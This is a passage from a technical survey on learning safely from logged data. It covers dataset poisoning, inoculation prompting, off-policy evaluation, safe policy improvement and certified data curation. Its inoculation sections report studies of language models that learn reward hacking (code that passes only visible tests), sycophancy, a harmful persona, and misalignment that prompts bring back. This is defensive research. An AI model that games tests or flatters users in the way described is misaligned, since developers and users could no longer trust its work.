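where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 0.03$ alone and $L = 0.76$ with 100,000 similar clean examples. The model doesn't explain why Gemma learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

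A developer therefore can't show that a dataset is harmless by training on it alone, since it may have an effect only when combined with other data. It helps to know which model wrote each response, and to remove templates or tags that reveal the source before mixing the datasets. Clarke and colleagues suggest this remedy but haven't tested it.

### Labeling bad examples instead of removing them

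Removing bad responses from a log also removes any useful skills they show. Conditional training keeps the bad responses and labels every response as good or bad. The model learns to produce both kinds, and at deployment the developer always requests the good kind. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues found that using such labels during pre-training reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. The method is a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer with only two levels, so it also needs logged examples of good responses.

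Inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced at about the same time in 2025, requires a description of the bad behavior but not a label for each response. The developer adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out at deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with training responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

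Tan and colleagues also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B only on code that cheated by passing just the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model still wrote more correct programs than before training. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to at most 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

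Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the bad response less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that the prompts that bring out the bad behavior most strongly before training usually work best. Small changes in wording can matter, though. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

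The method also creates a gap in coverage. If every training prompt contains the request, the log has no examples without it, which is the situation at deployment. The model then falls back on its earlier behavior, which helps suppress bad traits but can also suppress good ones. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports this side effect and warns that it can make inoculation look more selective than it is. Varying the wording of the prompt sometimes recovered the good traits, but it often let the bad ones return too.

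Inoculated models can also still produce the bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses to prompts in the format of those 90 examples. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% with the inoculation prompt, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models.

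The model may therefore respond more to a prompt's form than to its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal state is closer to its state under the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad data with an invented word, and negating the sentence that contained the word often still brought out misaligned behavior. A run-time specification could likewise bring out misaligned behavior if it forbids a behavior in words that accompanied bad examples in training.

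Clean data can strengthen the link between an inoculation prompt and misaligned answers. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating paired with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was 4.5%, close to the rate before training.

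*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the same contrast. Its method repeats a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, until they make up 25% of training, and gives them varied prompts that don't request the bad behavior. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. In six tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method preserved more of the wanted behavior on average than inoculating everything, and less of the unwanted behavior appeared under other prompts. Clean examples thus make the model's behavior depend more on the prompt, so unwanted behavior becomes less likely without the inoculation prompt and can become more likely with it.

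Reducing the risk under the inoculation prompt itself requires some clean responses under that prompt too. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad responses there with clean ones, the unwanted behavior fell roughly in proportion, as the clone formula predicts for a single kind of prompt. They also found that treating a bad example as clean let much more of the unwanted behavior through, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so inoculation is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

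Inoculation is less useful when the safe behavior requires something that is missing from the log. Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy on the math task by telling the model during training that the user was right. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a version of the task designed to rule out shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. The desired behavior includes correcting a false claim as well as not agreeing with it, and a log in which users are always right contains no examples of correction.

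## Testing a log against a safety target, and adding data

A developer can look for gaps like this one before deploying a policy. Off-policy evaluation uses a log produced by other policies to estimate how a new policy would perform. The standard method takes a weighted average of the logged episodes' returns. An episode's importance weight is the new policy's probability of choosing the logged actions divided by the behavior policy's probability of choosing them.

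### How much of a log counts

A few episodes with large weights can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures how much of the log remains useful. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a study of methods for evaluating language models, use the standard formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of records $n$ when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. Correct weights average 1, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. For single-step data, the average squared weight is at most the concentrability coefficient $C$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is at least about $n/C$.

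For longer episodes, $C$ compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, and the curse of horizon quickly shrinks the log's effective size. Suppose a new policy is so close to the old one that the squared weight for a single step averages 1.1. A log of single steps would lose only 9% of its effective size. Over 50 independent steps, the average squared weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, so 10,000 episodes have an effective size of about 85.

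Selecting among a language model's responses similarly reduces the effective sample size. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) considers policies that generate $N$ responses and keep the highest-scoring one. On 3,973 math prompts, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 at $N = 1$ to about 25 at $N = 256$.

### When the log has no relevant records

Suppose every logged trip took the usual route, at a cost of 2. A new policy takes an untried exit on 20% of trips, and the exit costs 50. Its true expected cost is $0.8\times 2 + 0.2\times 50 = 11.6$. Each logged trip has a weight of 0.8, so the weighted average gives an estimate of 1.6, which leaves out the cost of the exit.

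Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that missing support makes this kind of estimate too low. A low estimate is cautious for rewards, which they were estimating, but dangerous for costs. A developer can make the cost estimate err high instead by estimating how far costs fall below the maximum possible cost, then subtracting the result from that maximum. With a maximum of 50, each logged trip scores 48 because it cost 2. The weighted average score is 38.4, so the expected cost can be as high as $50 - 38.4 = 11.6$.

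In this example, the average weight shows the problem because it is 0.8 instead of 1, but the effective sample size doesn't, because all the weights are equal. Many developers divide by the average weight to reduce noise, but here that raises the estimate only to 2 and removes this sign of the problem.

Landesberg and Narayan found a similar problem with real text when they compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about what chance would give. The log contained too few responses of the kind the new policies usually produce. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of logged responses were typical of the new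 policy. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on a log when this share is below 70%, and only near-copies of the logged policy met that threshold.

The probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the logged policy, every weight should be 1, so the effective sample size should equal the size of the log. Before smoothing, it was 26% of that.

Off-policy evaluation is more practical when there are few possible actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a chatbot's choice of tool and style at each turn, not the exact words of its replies. At most 0.29% of the importance weights reached the cap of 50. The paper limits its claims to single turns and doesn't estimate a policy's effect over a whole conversation.

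A learned model of outcomes can reduce the dependence on weights. The doubly robust method starts with the model's prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on logged data. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends the method to problems with many steps. The log has no data on the untried exit, though, so the estimate for it depends entirely on the model's uncorrected prediction.

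In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose treatments that clinicians might choose, then used a separate value estimate to pick among them. On held-out hospital records, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 above the clinicians' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Choosing among likely treatments kept the importance weights more manageable than searching all treatments for the highest estimated value. But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction doesn't guarantee that the records cover every treatment the policy selects.

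### Showing that a harm is rare

A rare harm takes a lot of data to rule out, even with records from the right policy. If a policy causes a violation with probability $p$ in each episode, it completes $n$ independent episodes without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If $n$ episodes contain no violations, the violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To claim that a policy causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, a developer needs about 3,000 harm-free episodes from that policy.

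Passing this test takes a policy much safer than the claimed rate. A policy with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 would cause three violations on average during the test. A policy needs a rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of finishing without a violation.

A log from other policies may need $C$ times as many episodes as a log from the new policy to support the same safety claim. Suppose a violation is a crash that ends the episode, and the recorded state contains everything that affects the chance of a crash. The new policy visits each state-action pair at most $C$ times as often as the log does, so its crash rate is at most $C$ times the log's. If none of $n$ logged episodes contains a crash, the new policy's crash rate is below about $3C/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes up to 30,000 crash-free logged episodes when $C$ is 10, and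 no number of them is enough when $C$ is infinite.

This calculation is simplest when the log contains no crashes. If the log includes crashes by reckless drivers, the developer has to use the weights again to estimate how often the new policy would act as those drivers did in the same situations.

### Methods that can decline to change the policy

Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy. If coverage is poor, a developer should report a range of possible values and put off deployment until more data are available. Some learning algorithms have a similar safeguard built in.

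The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns a new policy only if it passes a statistical test:

1. Set aside four fifths of the logged trajectories for the test.
2. Use the rest to find one candidate policy that should perform well and pass.
3. Use the test trajectories and their importance weights to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected reward. The bound must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.
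4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Testing only one candidate matters because each additional test gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. Repeating the procedure as new data arrive also increases this risk. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the probability of approving any bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the limit after ten rounds is 50%, rather than the 10% given by the original bound.

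In a simulation where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the most rigorous version of the test approved an improvement after 900 trajectories. Another version, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50. It relies on an approximation, but bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases across all the experiments, under the permitted 5%.

Thomas and colleagues call a policy safe if its reward is high enough. To test a cost limit instead, a developer could use the reversed score from the exit example. The method needs the action probabilities of the behavior policy that produced each trajectory, which can be hard to obtain for a log of human behavior. Its weights are also subject to the curse of horizon.

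Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid these weights. Their method, SPIBB, starts from a known baseline policy, normally the one that collected the data. If an action appears in a state fewer times than a chosen threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for it. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

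For example, suppose that in one situation the baseline brakes 60% of the time, coasts 39% and swerves 1%. Only five of the 500 logged records are swerves, which is below the threshold of 20. If coasting looks better than braking, SPIBB coasts 99% of the time and still swerves 1%, even if swerving is dangerous. A variant of SPIBB can make poorly tested actions less likely but never more likely, so it can stop swerving. The variant lacks SPIBB's theoretical guarantee, but it usually did better in the experiments.

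Laroche and colleagues repeated one test on 100,000 randomly generated logs from a small grid world. An ordinary learner sometimes produced very bad policies even from large logs, because actions that the baseline rarely took had happened to turn out well in the log. The SPIBB variant's average over its worst 1% of runs was still above the baseline. These results support the method better than its theorem does, because with a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 5\%$, the guarantee's error term for this grid is over 100, while the best possible policy has a value of 0.6.

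Like WSAC, SPIBB helps with a cost limit only if its baseline already meets that limit. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, 2021) adds safety constraints. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit on how far the policy can change, depending on the uncertainty in each state. The method in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) doesn't need to know the behavior policy. It recommends changes only where the evidence for them is strong and otherwise leaves the decision to whoever makes it now. It recommends few enough changes for a clinician to review.

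### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming test the data before training a policy on them. Their method is for developers who can't write down a cost function, but can tell which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode exceeded its budget. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to score states, using comparisons between clips. The clip with the higher total score should be the safer one.
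2. Score every logged trajectory by averaging the scores of its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each one yes or no for whether it exceeded the budget.
4. Take the top-scoring 15% of the log and use the labels to test whether the unsafe share is at most $\alpha$. If this selection passes, test larger ones, up to 70% of the log, and stop at the first failure.
5. Clone the last selection that passed.

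If even the top 15% fails, the method issues no certificate. It then clones a selection based on a cautious estimate of how much of the log is safe, and reports the selection as uncertified.

The probability of certifying a selection with an unsafe share above $\alpha$ is guaranteed to be at most $\delta$. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 25% and $\delta$ was 10%. About 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15% of the log, and that selection passes if at most about four of those 30 are unsafe. Poor scores make it harder to find a selection that passes, but they don't weaken the guarantee.

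Even with the guarantee, more than 10% of the certificates issued can be wrong. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw of labels on the PointGoal2 task, the method issued a certificate only about 5% of the time, and all of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal1, it issued one 65% of the time, and about 7% of those were wrong. A developer can use the labels to estimate how often the method would issue a certificate, and has little reason to trust one if the method would rarely issue it.

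The method kept the average cost within budget on 12 of 15 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. It issued certificates on only four of them, so the other eight successes came from uncertified selections. The table compares clones trained on different parts of the same logs:

| Data used for cloning | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|
| All trajectories | 2 of 15 |
| Random selection | 1 of 15 |
| Trajectories with the highest rewards | 0 of 15 |
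| Truly safe short segments | 2 of 15 |
| Truly safe whole trajectories | 12 of 15 |
| Selection by a classifier trained on 200 labels | 11 of 15 |
| Certified safety curation | 12 of 15 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from selecting whole trajectories. Learning the scores from comparisons added only one task over the simple classifier, but it left the 200 labels free for testing the selection. All the labels and comparisons came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judges. A 25% unsafe share is a loose target. The method almost never issued a certificate at 10%, and never did at 5%.

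### Why clean data can still produce an unsafe policy

On two tasks, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even cloning every truly safe trajectory produced an unsafe policy. The average costs were 32.9 and 44.2, against a budget of 25, so identifying the safe trajectories more accurately would not have helped. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the logs lack a usable safe subset, but their PointCircle2 results suggest that the limit was in cloning. On that task, a Constrained Decision Transformer trained on the whole log had an average cost of 10.2 when they requested a cost of 5, and it earned more reward than the clone of the safe trajectories. On PointButton2, none of the methods they tried stayed within budget, so the log itself may be the obstacle.

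The third failure was on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The method issued no certificate, but only 14.5% of the selection it fell back on was unsafe, below the 25% limit. The clone's average cost was 58.9, against a budget of 20. Training on a larger selection made with the same scores lowered the cost to 14.6, so the cautious selection probably left out data that the clone needed. Results on this task varied widely between training runs.

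Haroon and Fleming also tested a common alternative, which keeps all the data but gives safer-looking steps more weight. Suppose every episode has 1,000 steps, and each step offers a safe and a risky action. A fifth of the logged trajectories contain only safe actions, and 70% of the actions in the rest are safe, so 76% of all logged actions are safe. If safe actions count 20 times as much as risky ones, a policy cloned from the log chooses the safe action 98.4% of the time. Its chance of completing an episode without a risky action is only about one in six million. Raising that chance to 99% would take a weight of about 31,000. Cloning only the fully safe trajectories gives a policy that never takes the risky action.

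The example shows a weakness of weighted cloning, since a learner that chose the action with the lowest logged cost would also be safe. The same weakness appeared in the benchmark, where weighted cloning had average costs of 235 and 169 on two running tasks with a budget of 20, even with the exact cost of every step. On one navigation task, sharper weights brought the cost within budget but reduced the reward considerably.

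Selected data can also help other learners. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on three certified selections for each of the four certified tasks, and all 36 training runs stayed within budget. On CarGoal1, its average cost fell from 36.9 to 6.8, against a budget of 25, but its reward also fell, from 26.1 to 7.5. Requesting lower costs from the version trained on the whole log had made almost no difference.

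With $\alpha$ at 40%, the transformer's cost on PointGoal1 was 41.5, compared with 36.8 with the whole log. A clone can tolerate some unsafe trajectories because it averages over its data, but a model that aims for high reward is more likely to imitate the unsafe trajectories that earned the most.

### What new data can add

Some failures appear only when the policy runs. Haroon and Fleming trained five clones on PointCircle1, where the cost budget was 25, and ran each one for 2,000 new episodes. Three clones averaged costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. The size and purity of the selected data were poor predictors of which clones would fail. These tests also supported a stronger claim than the data certificate, because they bounded the expected cost of the policies themselves. On 10 of the 15 tasks, the bound was within budget for all five clones.

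New data can also help a learner improve, and the options carry different risks:

| New data | What they add | Risk during collection | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | the trained policy's actual costs | harm if the policy is unsafe | many episodes for rare harms |
| Online learning | results of actions the learner chooses | harm from trying uncertain actions | supervision and time |
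| Runs at a missing constraint level | evidence for a stricter or laxer target | usually low for stricter behavior, higher for laxer | lost reward or extra harm |
| Expert corrections | better actions in states the policy reaches | the policy must first reach those states | experts' time |

Even a little online learning can make a log more useful. In the hill-climbing task, Thomas and colleagues either collected 200 trajectories with the initial policy or collected the same number in batches, switching to a better policy whenever one passed the safety test. The first approach reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The approved policies visited better parts of the problem, so their data provided stronger evidence for further improvements. SaFormer's case is harder because the new behavior had to be stricter than anything in the log, and the early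 attempts exceeded the limit.

Old data can mislead an online learner if conditions have changed. For example, a driving log from summer may be a poor guide to winter roads. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, propose keeping two estimates of how the environment works, one from new data alone and one from old and new data combined. The learner uses whichever is more reliable. They prove that the log speeds up learning if it has good coverage and the environment has changed little, and that otherwise the learner's guarantee is no worse than without the log. The developer must know an upper limit on how much the environment has changed. The guarantee covers only lost reward, and the algorithm learns by trying promising but uncertain actions, so a safety-critical system would need a separate limit on the harm those actions could cause.

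Targeted collection needs far fewer runs than extending the log with the old mix of behavior. In the delivery robot example, suppose the slow, safe route makes up 100 of 10,000 logged runs. Adding 900 slow runs raises its share to about 9%. The coefficient for a cost limit of zero falls from 100 to 10.9, and with a cap of 5 on the coefficient, the lowest supported cost falls from 4.75 to about 2.7. The old mix would take about 90,000 runs to produce 900 more slow ones. The extra slow runs cause no harm, but each earns 6 less than a fast run. Runs on the untried middle route could cause harm, because its cost is unknown until the robot takes it.

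This kind of collection requires someone who can already behave at the missing constraint level. Expert corrections require less, because the expert only has to say what the policy should have done. Levine and colleagues' bounds show that correct labels for states a clone reaches by itself can stop small errors from building up. Reaching those states is the risky part, and a simulator removes that risk if it is accurate enough. On a real road, a safety driver may have to take over, and the log should mark each takeover. A correction shows only what the expert would do, so it adds little evidence about how much harm the uncorrected action would have caused.

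Fresh responses from a language model are cheap to generate and do no harm if nobody sees or acts on them. The main expense is judging them. Landesberg and Narayan scored all the responses with an inexpensive automated judge, then corrected the scores using a small set of more reliable labels from GPT-5. This ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly on average. With GPT-5 labels for 5% of the data, it ranked 99% correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling all the data with GPT-5. They also checked whether the correction still worked for each new policy, and the correction failed for one they had deliberately made unhelpful. A safety test would need similar checks, with labels from judges who can recognize the harm in question.

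Developers also have to keep some new data out of training. If they use the same episodes to help choose a policy and then to test it, the result will tend to look too good. If they retrain after a test, the policy changes, so they have to restart the count toward the 3,000 clean episodes.
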